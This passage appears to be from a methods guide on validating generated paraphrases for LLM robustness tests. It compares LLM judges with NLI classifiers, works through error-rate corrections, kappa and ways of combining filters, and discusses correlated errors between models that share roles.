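Replacing "paraphrases" with "semantically equivalent" in the prompt nearly eliminated false acceptances on the easy pairs but lowered recall by 29 percentage points. Adding two positive and two negative examples to the "paraphrases" prompt had a similar effect, with a false-acceptance rate of 2.1% and a recall of 68%. Michail and colleagues rank the "paraphrases" prompt first overall because their score weights different kinds of error equally. A tester who needs a set with few false paraphrases could reasonably prefer one of the stricter prompts.

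The very similar pairs are the most relevant to a paraphrase check, since a generator meant to preserve meaning will mostly produce pairs like these. The annotators accepted only 109 of the 338, so rejecting every pair would have been wrong 32% of the time, a lower error rate than any of the prompts achieved.

A check that does well on one dataset can do badly on another. With the "paraphrases" prompt, Llama was wrong on 0.9% of the pairs from SICK, a dataset of mostly simple sentences, and on 44.7% of those from PAWS-X, where many pairs have almost the same words in a different order. A small classifier trained on sentence pairs like those in PAWS-X was wrong on 15.2% of PAWS-X, but it accepted 46.6% of the pairs with low similarity ratings in STS-B. Before relying on a published error rate, a tester should compare the dataset with the paraphrases to be checked.

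Llama made some basic errors. With all three prompts, it rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster". It also accepted a pair in which one sentence said that the coming threat was not from sleeper cells and the other called sleeper cells the only significant threat. Llama 3 8B is small and old by current standards, and the researchers ran a compressed version, so newer judges should make fewer such mistakes. But a stricter prompt is still likely to lower recall along with the false-acceptance rate, and the tester has to measure both for each new judge.

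### When the validation uses a different criterion

Guard models label the replies of other language models as safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied whether these labels stay the same when a reply is reworded. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the rewordings and judged whether they preserved the meaning. To validate it as a judge, the researchers ran it on the 1,379 test pairs of STS-B and counted a pair as equivalent if people had rated its similarity at 4 or higher.

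The paper's main text gives the judge's precision as over 90% on high-similarity pairs. According to the appendix, however, precision was 64% and recall 57% when a pair needed a rating of 4 to count as equivalent, the threshold the researchers adopted. Precision rises to 94% if a rating of 3 is enough, but that is a much looser standard. It also rises to 92% if the judge must give "Yes" a probability of at least 0.98, but the judge then accepts only 24 pairs, two of them wrongly, and recall drops to 6.5%. With so few pairs, the true precision could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%.

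Even a rating of 4 is a generous standard for equivalence. 338 test pairs reach it, the same number as in PARAPHRASUS, so these are almost certainly the pairs that Michail and colleagues relabelled. Their annotators accepted only 109 of them as paraphrases. The guard-model judge accepted 301 of all the STS-B pairs. If no pair rated below 4 is a paraphrase, the judge's precision by the annotators' standard is at most 109 / 301, or 36%.

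The paraphrases in the study follow another criterion. Pinneri and Louizos list "Let's move on to another topic" as a paraphrase of "I cannot assist with that". This probably isn't the judge's mistake, since people wrote a nearly identical line for a set of refusals meant to serve the same communicative goal. Both sentences turn down a request, so the pair is acceptable if the criterion is the same intent. It fails the stricter criteria because the original says what the speaker can't do, while the paraphrase suggests changing the topic. Sentence-similarity ratings can't show how well a judge applies the looser criterion, because two refusals may share little literal meaning.

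Another pair in the paper is harder to defend as a paraphrase. "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would still let authorised people in. One guard model's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, enough to change the label from unsafe to safe. Pinneri and Louizos present this as an unstable score, but the two replies give different instructions and could deserve different scores.

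The safest way to validate a judge is to label a sample of the study's own candidate paraphrases under its own criterion. A public benchmark helps rule out poor judges early, but it can't replace that sample.

### How far to trust human labels

Careful readers also disagree. In PARAPHRASUS, a semantics researcher and a student labelled the 338 similar pairs and disagreed on 56 of them (kappa 0.63). They resolved 43 of these in discussion and counted the other 13 as non-paraphrases, reasoning that it is easier to argue for a difference in meaning than to prove there is none. This rule is sensible for a strict test, but a different one would have changed the measured precision of every judge.

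Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, tested whether repeating an experiment with new people would produce similar judgements. In the original 2021 experiment, crowd workers saw a question and two paraphrases of it from different generators, and chose the paraphrase that better preserved the meaning. The experiment covered 200 questions and four generators. Arvan and Parde recruited new workers on another platform and again had three people judge each comparison.

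Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.539. If the workers chose each side about equally often, two of them agreed on roughly 77% of comparisons, compared with 50% by guessing. But the totals barely changed. The score in the table is the percentage of comparisons that a generator won minus the percentage it lost.

| Generator | Original score | Score in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
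| VAE | 58 | 57 |
| SEPARATOR | −6 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −45 |

The ranking was the same both times, so fairly noisy judgements can still show which of two generators is better. The workers couldn't call a tie, which probably lowered their agreement because some choices were between equally good or equally bad paraphrases. Giving a yes or no to a single paraphrase is a different task, so the kappa of 0.539 isn't a direct estimate of agreement in paraphrase audits.

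Labelling errors distort an estimate of precision more, because they don't cancel out. Suppose 98% of the accepted pairs are valid and one annotator mislabels 5% of all pairs at random. Nearly all of these errors will mark valid pairs as invalid, and the measured precision will be about 93%. With a majority vote among three such annotators, it will be about 97%. This assumes the annotators make independent mistakes, which is too optimistic for ambiguous pairs. When a check is very good, most of its apparent errors may be the annotators' own, so someone should reread every pair on which the annotators and the check disagree.

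For a small test, people can read every paraphrase. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, tested five models on 200 opinion questions, each with five human-validated paraphrases. At twenty seconds each, one person could compare all 1,000 paraphrases with their originals in less than six hours. Checking every paraphrase is especially useful for opinion questions, because one loaded word can make a paraphrase invalid.

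The drawback of full validation is the small number of questions. If a model changes its answer on 10% of 200 questions, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, which may be too wide to distinguish two similar models. Full validation also still requires several annotators, because a single annotator's mistakes would end up in the test.

### Correcting the acceptance rate

Once a tester has measured a check's errors, they can use them to estimate how many candidates in a new batch are valid without labelling that batch. They start from the formula in the section on LLM judges, in which the acceptance rate a depends on the valid share v, the recall r and the false-acceptance rate f:

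a = v × r + (1 − v) × f = f + v × (r − f)

Subtracting f and dividing by r − f gives

v = (a − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper on estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way. Both papers write it with the specificity, which is the share of invalid items that the judge rejects, or 1 − f:

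v = (a + specificity − 1) / (r + specificity − 1)

In the invented example, the LLM judge accepts 84% of candidates and has a recall of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60:

v = (0.84 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55 = 0.80

The NLI check accepts only 68%, but its recall and specificity are both 0.80, so the correction gives the same answer:

v = (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

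The raw acceptance rate was 4 points too high for the judge and 12 points too low for the NLI check. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the share of valid candidates at which the error changes direction. For this judge, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The acceptance rate overstates the generator's quality when fewer than 89% of the candidates are valid and understates it when more are.

The corrected estimate also has a margin of error, which depends on the size of the new batch and on how many labelled pairs were used to estimate r and f. Suppose annotators have labelled 200 random candidates, 160 valid and 40 invalid, and the judge has then checked a new batch of 1,000. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the estimate of 80% a margin of about 8.5 percentage points. Labelling 200 random candidates from the new batch and ignoring the judge would give a margin of 5.5 points.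 For a single batch and a judge this lenient, labelling a sample of the batch is better than correcting the judge's estimate.

The correction is more useful when the judge is accurate. With a recall of 97%, a false-acceptance rate of 5% and a very large batch, the same 200 labels would give a margin of about 2.7 points. The correction can also save work when a tester compares many generators, because the tester can use one set of labels for all of them.

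*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when r and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. In the invented example the difference is 0.55, so an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in the estimate. For a judge that accepted 95% of valid and 85% of invalid candidates, the error would be 10 points.

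Reusing the labels also assumes that r and f are the same for the new candidates. Lee and colleagues prefer this correction to some alternatives partly because it still works when the new batch has a different share of valid items. It doesn't work if invalid items become harder to detect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies error rates from 164 labelled pairs to 65,704 others and acknowledges the same assumption.

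Suppose a second generator also writes 80% valid candidates but makes subtler mistakes, and the judge accepts 70% of the invalid ones instead of 40%. The acceptance rate rises to 90%. With the old error rates, the correction gives 0.50 / 0.55, or 91%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected 90%. A tester who changes the generator should therefore label at least a small new sample of its candidates, concentrating on the invalid ones, before reusing the old error rates.

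## Comparing and combining the two checks

A tester who runs an LLM judge and an NLI check on the same candidates can compare their verdicts before anyone labels any pairs. In the invented example of 1,000 candidates, the judge accepted 840 and the NLI check accepted 680, but these totals don't show how many candidates passed both.

That number depends on whether the two checks tend to make mistakes on the same candidates. Suppose their verdicts are independent among the valid candidates and, separately, among the invalid ones. The judge accepts 95% of the 800 valid candidates and the NLI check accepts 80% of those, so both accept 800 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 608. Both also accept 200 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 16 of the invalid candidates. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

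| Invented example | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 608 | 16 | 624 |
| Only the LLM judge accepts | 152 | 64 | 216 |
| Only the NLI check accepts | 32 | 24 | 56 |
| Neither accepts | 8 | 96 | 104 |

Without human labels, a tester sees only the last column.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The checks gave the same verdict on 624 + 104 = 728 candidates, so their raw agreement is 72.8%. But two checks that accept most candidates will often agree by luck. If the judge had accepted a random 84% of the candidates and the NLI check a random 68%, they would still have agreed on

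0.84 × 0.68 + 0.16 × 0.32 = 0.622

or 62.2%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (0.728 − 0.622) / (1 − 0.622) = 0.28

Kappa could not have reached 1 here, because the judge accepted 160 more candidates than the NLI check did. Even if the judge had accepted every candidate that the NLI check accepted, the two would have agreed on 84% of all candidates, and kappa would have been 0.58.

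Kappa also depends on the generator. The next table keeps the two invented checks and their error rates, and changes only the share of valid candidates. The 62% and 96% shares are those of the worst and best generators in the *InfiniteScienceGym* audit.

| Valid candidates | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 69.0% | 53.5% | 0.33 |
| 80% | 72.8% | 62.2% | 0.28 |
| 96% | 76.2% | 73.6% | 0.10 |

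With the best generator, raw agreement is highest and kappa is lowest. The checks agree beyond chance only because both tend to accept valid candidates and reject invalid ones. When almost every candidate is valid, there is very little for them to reject together, and most of their rejections are separate mistakes. If v is the share of valid candidates, r each check's recall and f its false-acceptance rate, the top half of the kappa formula works out as

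raw agreement − chance agreement = 2 × v × (1 − v) × (r − f for the judge) × (r − f for the NLI check)

In the running example this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.106. The term v × (1 − v) is largest when half the candidates are valid and approaches zero as the share of valid candidates nears 100%. A kappa of 0.10 may therefore mean that the generator is good, and kappas from studies with different generators are hard to compare.

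A very lenient check has a similar effect. On the 338 very similar sentence pairs in PARAPHRASUS, Michail and colleagues found almost no agreement beyond chance between a trained paraphrase classifier and either Llama 3 8B or people. The classifier had accepted almost half of the pairs with low similarity ratings, so it probably accepted nearly all of the very similar ones. A check that accepts everything has a kappa of zero with any check that rejects something.

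Low raw agreement can also come with a higher kappa. In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier and an LLM judge labelled a model's answers by the kind of language disorder they resembled. They agreed on only 42% of the answers, but kappa was 0.31, slightly higher than in the invented example. These figures imply chance agreement of only about 16%. When the choice was between two labels, kappa was 0.00. Raw agreement and kappa are therefore hard to interpret without each other and the two acceptance rates.

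### What the disagreements show

In the running example, the checks disagree on 272 candidates. The judge accepts 216 of them and the other check accepts the remaining 56. This split shows that the judge is more lenient, but not which check is right. The leniency was already clear from the two acceptance totals, which differ by the same 160 (216 − 56).

According to the human labels, 152 of the 216 candidates that only the judge accepted are valid, so the judge was right about 70% of them. The other 64 are four fifths of all the invalid candidates that the judge accepted. The 152 valid ones are also most of the 160 valid candidates that the NLI check rejected. If a tester has time to read only one group, this is the one to read, because it contains most of the mistakes of both checks.

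Sorting the disagreements by cause also helps. The pairs below are invented, except the one about the monarch, and the verdicts are what a typical judge and classifier could plausibly give.

| Cause | Original | Candidate | LLM judge | NLI check | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier can't handle an unusual question form | How many US states border Mexico? | If you counted the US states that touch Mexico, what total would you reach? | accept | reject | yes |
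| The judge overlooks a dropped constraint | How many African countries had over 50 million people in 2020? | How many African countries have over 50 million people? | accept | reject | no |
| The classifier relies on shared words | Which team beat Brazil in the semi-final? | Which team did Brazil beat in the semi-final? | reject | accept | no |
| The candidate answers the question | When a person holds the office of monarch, what restrictions do they face? | When a person holds the office of monarch, they are restricted in power. | reject | accept | no |
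| The judge objects to a change of tone | Why is the sky blue? | Hey, any idea why the sky is blue? | reject | accept | depends on the criterion |

Each cause has a different remedy. If most of the disagreements look like the first pair, the tester can turn the questions into statements before running the classifier. For missed constraints, the tester can write a more detailed judge prompt or check dates and numbers separately. Disagreements about tone mean the tester hasn't told the judge whether tone matters.

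The monarch pair comes from *VWEN* (Nguyen, 2026), which trained small models to paraphrase Vietnamese. Some were trained on a dataset with almost no questions, and these models turned 16 to 26% of the questions they were asked to paraphrase into statements. Between 60 and 68% of those statements passed a bidirectional entailment check with a threshold of 0.80. An LLM judge should easily reject them if asked whether both texts request the same information. A line of code that looks for a question mark should also reject them, but it would reject valid requests like "Tell me which restrictions a monarch faces" too.

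An NLI rejection is weak evidence too that a paraphrase has changed the meaning. To find non-paraphrases for training, Nguyen looked at pairs that had failed entailment in both directions. The classifier was wrong about roughly half of them, so Nguyen used only those that an LLM also judged to differ in meaning. Similarly, half of the 320 candidates that the invented NLI check rejects are valid paraphrases. A tester who treats every rejected candidate as a bad paraphrase would greatly underestimate the generator.

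### Rules for combining the verdicts

The simplest ways to combine the checks are to accept a candidate only if both accept it, or to accept it if either does. If the checks make independent errors, requiring both to accept multiplies their recalls (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76) and their false-acceptance rates (0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08). The last row of the table assumes that people read only the candidates on which the checks disagree and make no mistakes.

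| Rule (invented example) | Accepted | Precision | Recall | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge alone | 840 | 90.5% | 95% | 40% |
| NLI check alone | 680 | 94.1% | 80% | 20% |
| Both must accept | 624 | 97.4% | 76% | 8% |
| Either may accept | 896 | 88.4% | 99% | 52% |
| Both accept, or people approve after a disagreement | 808 | 98.0% | 99% | 8% |

For most robustness tests, the best automatic rule is to require paraphrases to pass both checks. This cuts the share of invalid paraphrases in the test from 9.5% with the judge alone to 2.6%. If the two checks tend to accept the same invalid candidates, more than 16 invalid candidates will get through and the gain will be smaller.

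When both checks must accept a paraphrase, they reject 192 valid candidates, compared with 40 for the judge alone. A tester can replace these by generating more. To get 1,000 accepted paraphrases, the generator has to write about 1,190 candidates with the judge alone and about 1,600 with both checks. The extra candidates make up the number of paraphrases, but they don't restore any unusual question forms that the NLI check tends to reject.

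A strict rule can also remove whole questions. Suppose the generator writes ten candidates per question and the tester drops any question with fewer than five accepted paraphrases. If candidates are accepted independently, the judge alone would remove about 0.2% of questions, and requiring both checks would remove about 13%. The real loss could be larger, because most candidates for a hard-to-paraphrase question may fail together. The remaining questions would then be the ones that are easy to reword.

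Accepting a candidate if either check accepts it is a poor final filter, because more than half of the invalid candidates would pass. It is better suited to a first pass before people read the rest. In the example, it discards 104 candidates, only 8 of them valid, but this reduces their reading by only about a tenth.

Having people settle the disagreements is a much better use of their time. At twenty seconds a pair, one person could read all 272 in about an hour and a half. Human review of these pairs gives slightly higher precision than requiring paraphrases to pass both checks, and it recovers nearly all the valid candidates that rule would reject. It is less practical for a set as large as Lunardi and colleagues' 264,761 paraphrases, where the same rate of disagreement would leave about 72,000 pairs to read.

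If candidates must pass both checks, the tester can reduce the number of judge calls by running the NLI check first and sending only the 680 accepted candidates to the judge. The order doesn't change the final set. But without the judge's verdicts on the other 320, the tester can't build the cross-table or calculate kappa. A reasonable compromise is to run both checks on every candidate in a pilot sample and run them in sequence on the rest.

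### A filter that requires both

Faghih and colleagues used such a filter in *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026). GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates from prompts that each included either a structural tip, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. The researchers then discarded near-copies, which were candidates that had at least 80% of the shorter text's words in common with the original.

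The remaining candidates had to pass two checks. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as the judge, was prompted to answer YES or NO on whether the two questions could be used interchangeably, made the same assumptions and could be answered in the same way. The NLI classifier *bart-large-mnli* then had to score entailment at 0.75 or higher in both directions. The paper doesn't specify whether that score accounts for the neutral label, so it is unclear how well the classifier detected lost details.

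To validate the filter, five annotators judged whether the two questions in each of 1,252 pairs "ask the exact same thing". The pairs came from two benchmarks of factual questions, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, and two of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH-500.

| Benchmark | Labelled pairs | Agreement between annotators and filter |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 232 | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA | 460 | 96.9% |
| MATH-500 | 180 | 94.6% |
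| GSM8K | 380 | 92.4% |

It's unclear from the appendix whether the annotators saw any pairs that the filter had rejected. The appendix presents the result as confirmation that "retained paraphrases preserve semantic meaning", which suggests that they saw only accepted pairs. If so, the agreement is the filter's precision, and the annotators judged 2 to 8% of the paraphrases in the test invalid. If they also saw rejected pairs, the figures combine precision with correct rejections, and we can't separate the two.

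Either way, these are good results. The lower agreement on the maths problems is unsurprising, since a word problem contains more conditions that a paraphrase can lose. But the paper doesn't report how many candidates each check rejected, so we can't tell whether the NLI classifier removed a large share of the paraphrases the judge had accepted or almost none.

### What a second judge removed

Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter version on GSM8K, in which a second LLM judge had to agree with GPT-4.1-mini. They report the average number of paraphrases left per question.

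| Judges that had to agree | Paraphrases per question | Removed by the second judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.44 | none |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 | 7.30 | 1.14 (14%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini | 4.37 | 4.07 (48%) |

GPT-5 rejected about one in seven of the paraphrases that had passed the original filter, and GPT-5.4-mini rejected almost half. Agreement with the annotators rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%, although the paper doesn't specify which second judge was used for the higher figure.

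The annotators' labels give a rough estimate of how many of these rejections were mistakes. If 92.4% is the precision of the original filter, about 0.64 of the 8.44 paraphrases per question were invalid. Even if GPT-5.4-mini removed all of those, the other 3.43 paraphrases it removed per question would be valid. By the annotators' standard, at least 84% of its rejections would then be wrong, and it would have discarded at least 44% of the valid paraphrases. By the same calculation, at least 44% of GPT-5's rejections would be wrong, and it would have discarded at least 6% of the valid paraphrases.

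GPT-5.4-mini may still have been right to reject some of the paraphrases. The annotators could have missed small changes in long word problems, and the judge's prompt is stricter than the question the annotators answered. It covers assumptions, sentiment and whether the two versions are interchangeable in the same context. The generator was told to write some candidates in a casual or inquisitive tone, and a judge that applies "interchangeable" literally could reject many of those. But people accepted more than nine in ten of the paraphrases, so it is unlikely that half had changed the question.

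These averages also limit how often the two newer judges can have agreed with each other. GPT-5 accepted 86% of the paraphrases that had passed the original filter and GPT-5.4-mini accepted 52%, so they must have disagreed on at least 35%. Their raw agreement was therefore at most 65%, and their kappa at most 0.29, assuming that all three averages cover the same questions. The gap shows how much a filter can depend on the choice of judge. A set described as "verified by an LLM judge" could have seven paraphrases per question or four, and the smaller set doesn't necessarily have a much lower share of paraphrases that change the meaning.

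The target models' measured inconsistency was broadly similar under all three versions of the filter, which gives some reassurance about the study's main findings.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih et al., October 2026) measures the share of equivalent wordings on which a model answers a question correctly, and it used a similar filter. GPT-4.1-mini again wrote the candidates, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged them, so no model judged its own paraphrases. The NLI classifier and its threshold stayed the same. The study added a benchmark of general knowledge and one of tool use, and kept only questions with at least five valid wordings.

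It isn't clear that every candidate had to pass both judges, because the paper reports only that "the required judges" had to agree and doesn't list them for each benchmark. On GSM8K, the questions in the study had a median of seven wordings, well above the average of 4.37 that remained after GPT-5.4-mini's check in July. GPT-5.4-mini may not have been a required judge on that benchmark. The generator may also have written more candidates this time, and dropping questions with fewer than five wordings raises the median.

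The October paper reports 96.9 to 98.0% agreement between annotators and the filter on 1,072 pairs described as retained. The July paper has the same number of pairs for each benchmark and the same percentages for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. The two papers probably share at least some of their labels, so the later figures shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The five annotators divided the pairs among themselves, and the October paper reports only how often they agreed with the filter, not with each other.

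### Studies that report the two verdicts separately

Papers that use both checks on paraphrases tend to report the joint filter but not how often the two checks agreed. A published kappa between an NLI check and an LLM judge on generated paraphrases is hard to find, though a few studies report something close.

*Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) used both checks to find which of GPT-4o's alternative endings to sentences from telephone conversations meant the same as what the speaker said. The researchers first used classifiers trained on MNLI, then switched to GPT-4o as the judge because the classifiers made too many errors and the neutral label was too ambiguous. On a hand-labelled sample of 400, the NLI approach was right 85% of the time and the judge 98%.

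If both percentages refer to the same 400 pairs, they nearly determine how often the two checks agreed. The NLI approach made about 60 errors and the judge about 8. With only two possible verdicts, the checks disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so they disagreed on 52 to 68 pairs. Their raw agreement was therefore 83 to 87%, and the judge was right in at least 88% of the disagreements. Calculating kappa would also require the two acceptance rates, which the paper doesn't give.

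The judge does much better here than in the invented example, but part of the difference may come from the criterion. The judge's prompt includes a worked example that accepts "The cat jumped over a dog" as a paraphrase of "The cat jumped over the dog". One of the example paraphrases in the generator's prompt adds that the cat did so "without making a sound". If the annotators were equally lenient about added details, some of the rejections counted as classifier errors would be correct in a strict robustness test. In addition, three quarters of the generated sentences were endings that GPT-4o had written without seeing the speaker's own, and many of those would be easy for a judge to reject.

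The two checks can agree far less often when the texts aren't ordinary sentences. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions, such as calls to a booking tool, that an AI agent took on repeated runs of the same task. GPT-4.1 labelled each pair of actions as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Its labels matched those of other language models on 95 to 98% of pairs, but matched those of a DeBERTa classifier on only 41.6%.

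Under the special definitions used here, two calls to the same tool counted as entailment if their arguments were equivalent and as contradiction if different arguments led to different outcomes. A classifier trained on sentences cannot infer these definitions from the two texts, so the low agreement is largely a sign that it was unsuited to the task. The high agreement among the language models does not prove that they were right. The result is a good reason to test the classifier on a small sample of paraphrased prompts that contain code or tool calls before using it to reject such paraphrases.

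In Nguyen's pipeline, an LLM scored 2,666 paraphrases that had already passed the NLI check and some later selection steps. It removed 51 of them (1.9%) for problems with meaning, fluency or following the instruction. In the invented example, the judge rejects 56 of the 680 candidates that pass the NLI check (8%). Nguyen's lower rate could mean that the NLI check had left few bad paraphrases or that the LLM was lenient. Human labels for a few dozen of the accepted paraphrases would help show which.

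A tester who has run both checks can publish the four totals of the cross-table without further testing, and readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa and both acceptance rates from them. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how well language models understand new Korean words, follows a good convention for comparing a judge with people by reporting raw agreement, kappa, the sample behind each figure and the direction of the disagreements. It also breaks the results down by the information the models had. Agreement between the judge and people was 91% (kappa 0.85) when the models had only the word, but 72% (kappa 0.57) when they defined it with information about its use. For paraphrases, the equivalent would be a separate cross-table for each kind of rewording, since two checks that agree about synonyms may not agree about changes of voice.

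## When the judge shares the generator's errors

The calculations in the last section assumed that the LLM judge and the NLI check make independent errors. If they tend to accept the same invalid paraphrases, they will agree more often, but requiring both to accept a paraphrase will catch fewer invalid ones.

Suppose that, in the invented example of 1,000 candidates, each check keeps its error rates. The judge still accepts 80 of the 200 invalid candidates and the NLI check still accepts 40, but all 40 are now among the judge's 80. The verdicts on the 800 valid candidates stay the same.

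| Invented example | Independent errors | Shared false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 624 (16 invalid) | 648 (40 invalid) |
| Only the LLM judge accepts | 216 | 192 |
| Only the NLI check accepts | 56 | 32 |
| Neither accepts | 104 | 128 |
| Raw agreement | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Precision if both must accept | 97.4% | 93.8% |
| Precision if people settle disagreements | 98.0% | 95.2% |

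The acceptance rates haven't changed, so chance agreement is still 62.2% and kappa is (0.776 − 0.622) / (1 − 0.622) = 0.41. A tester without human labels would see only that agreement had improved. But the share of invalid paraphrases in the accepted set has risen from 2.6% to 6.2%. With the NLI check alone, it would be 5.9%. Adding the judge now makes it slightly worse, because the judge removes 32 valid candidates and no invalid ones.

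A higher kappa doesn't always mean that the joint rule performs worse. If the checks instead shared their mistakes on valid candidates, with the NLI check rejecting all 40 that the judge rejected, kappa would rise to 0.45. The joint rule's precision would stay the same, and its recall would rise from 76 to 80%. We can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the checks share mistakes on valid or invalid candidates.

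Models can share errors for at least three reasons. One model may fill several roles in the same study, two models may come from the same family, and nearly all language models are trained on much of the same text.

### One model in several roles

In the July study by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the paraphrases and judged them. It was also one of the 13 main target models and one of four models that graded answers to factual questions. Each pair of roles creates a different risk.

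| Roles of the same model | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Generator and judge | It takes "What is the biggest city in Canada?" to be about population, writes "Which Canadian city has the most inhabitants?" and accepts the change for the same reason. |
| Generator and target | The paraphrases use wording that suits the model, so its answers change less than those of other models. |
| Judge and target | It rejects paraphrases that it misreads, which are the ones most likely to change its own answer. |
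| Grader and target | It marks its own wrong answer as right because it makes the same factual error twice. |
| Generator and grader | It writes an ambiguous paraphrase and later marks an answer to the other reading as wrong. |
| Judge and grader | It overlooks a dropped condition and later marks a correct answer to the changed question as wrong. |

A judge may share the generator's misreadings, which is another reason to measure its false-acceptance rate on that generator's paraphrases. A rate measured on other generators' paraphrases would not reflect these shared errors.

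Faghih and colleagues limited the grading risks by having four models compare each answer with a reference answer. A grade counted only if at least three of them agreed, including both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo. But all four graders were also target models, so grades of GPT-4.1-mini's own answers counted only if GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them.

It is unclear from the results whether GPT-4.1-mini benefited from its other roles. The study's mismatch rate is the share of questions on which a model's result for the original wording differs from its most common result across all wordings. GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest rate of the 13 models on both maths benchmarks, 2.7% on GSM8K and 4.1% on MATH-500. A built-in advantage would produce low rates, but GPT-4.1-mini also had the highest accuracy on the original wording of both benchmarks, and accurate models tend to be more stable.

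With GPT-4.1-mini as the only judge, the researchers measured an average mismatch rate of 9.3% across 15 models on GSM8K. The rate was 9.0% when GPT-5.4-mini also had to accept each paraphrase, and 8.7% when GPT-5 was the second judge instead. Most of the measured instability therefore doesn't depend on paraphrases that only GPT-4.1-mini would accept.

The change was larger than average for some of the most accurate models. With GPT-5 as the second judge, the mismatch rate fell from 2.7 to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1 to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. These drops are only about a dozen questions in a thousand, but they are between a third and a half of the original rates. Some of the removed paraphrases may have changed the question, but removing valid, difficult ones would also lower the rate.

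The second judges can't rule out errors that all three judges share, and all three come from OpenAI. GPT-4.1-mini still wrote every candidate and judged it first, so a second judge could remove an invalid paraphrase that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted but couldn't restore a valid one it had rejected. The team's October study didn't use GPT-4.1-mini as a judge, but it did use the other two OpenAI models.

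A model may also favour its own text without misreading anything. An early paper on this, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), defines self-preference as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models or people, and self-recognition as its ability to tell the two apart. By these definitions, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it, so hiding the author's name from the judge may not help.

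Judging whether two texts ask the same question is different from preferring one of them, and there is little evidence on whether self-preference affects equivalence judgements. In the PTEB study, Gemma gave its own paraphrases the lowest average grade. This counts against a strong self-preference, at least in Gemma, but those paraphrases also changed the most words and may have deserved the lower grade.

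### Different models, same mistakes

A judge can make the same mistakes as the generator even when the two are different models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
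|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so two models can agree on them more often than chance without any special link between the models. But coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6 on Hugging Face.

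More accurate models also shared more wrong answers. According to the researchers' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on HELM, compared with about 74% for two models one standard deviation above average. On Hugging Face, the difference was only 5 points. A tester who replaces a judge with an equally strong one from another company may therefore gain less independence than expected.

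In an extreme case on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

These percentages don't apply directly to a yes-or-no paraphrase check. When two such checks are both wrong about a pair, they always give the same verdict, because there is only one wrong answer. The relevant measure is how often they are wrong about the same pairs.

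*Error consistency*, a measure from research on image classifiers, captures this. It compares the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong with the share that their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

In the running example, the judge is right about 880 candidates and the NLI check about 800. If their errors are independent, the expected share of candidates on which both are right or both are wrong is 0.88 × 0.80 + 0.12 × 0.20 = 0.728. The observed share is also 0.728 in that case, so error consistency is 0. With shared false acceptances, the observed share is 0.776 and error consistency is (0.776 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728) = 0.18. Error consistency is a better warning sign than kappa, which was already 0.28 with independent errors. But it requires human labels, because the tester has to know when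 each check was right. Examining valid and invalid candidates separately is also safer, because shared errors have different consequences in each group.

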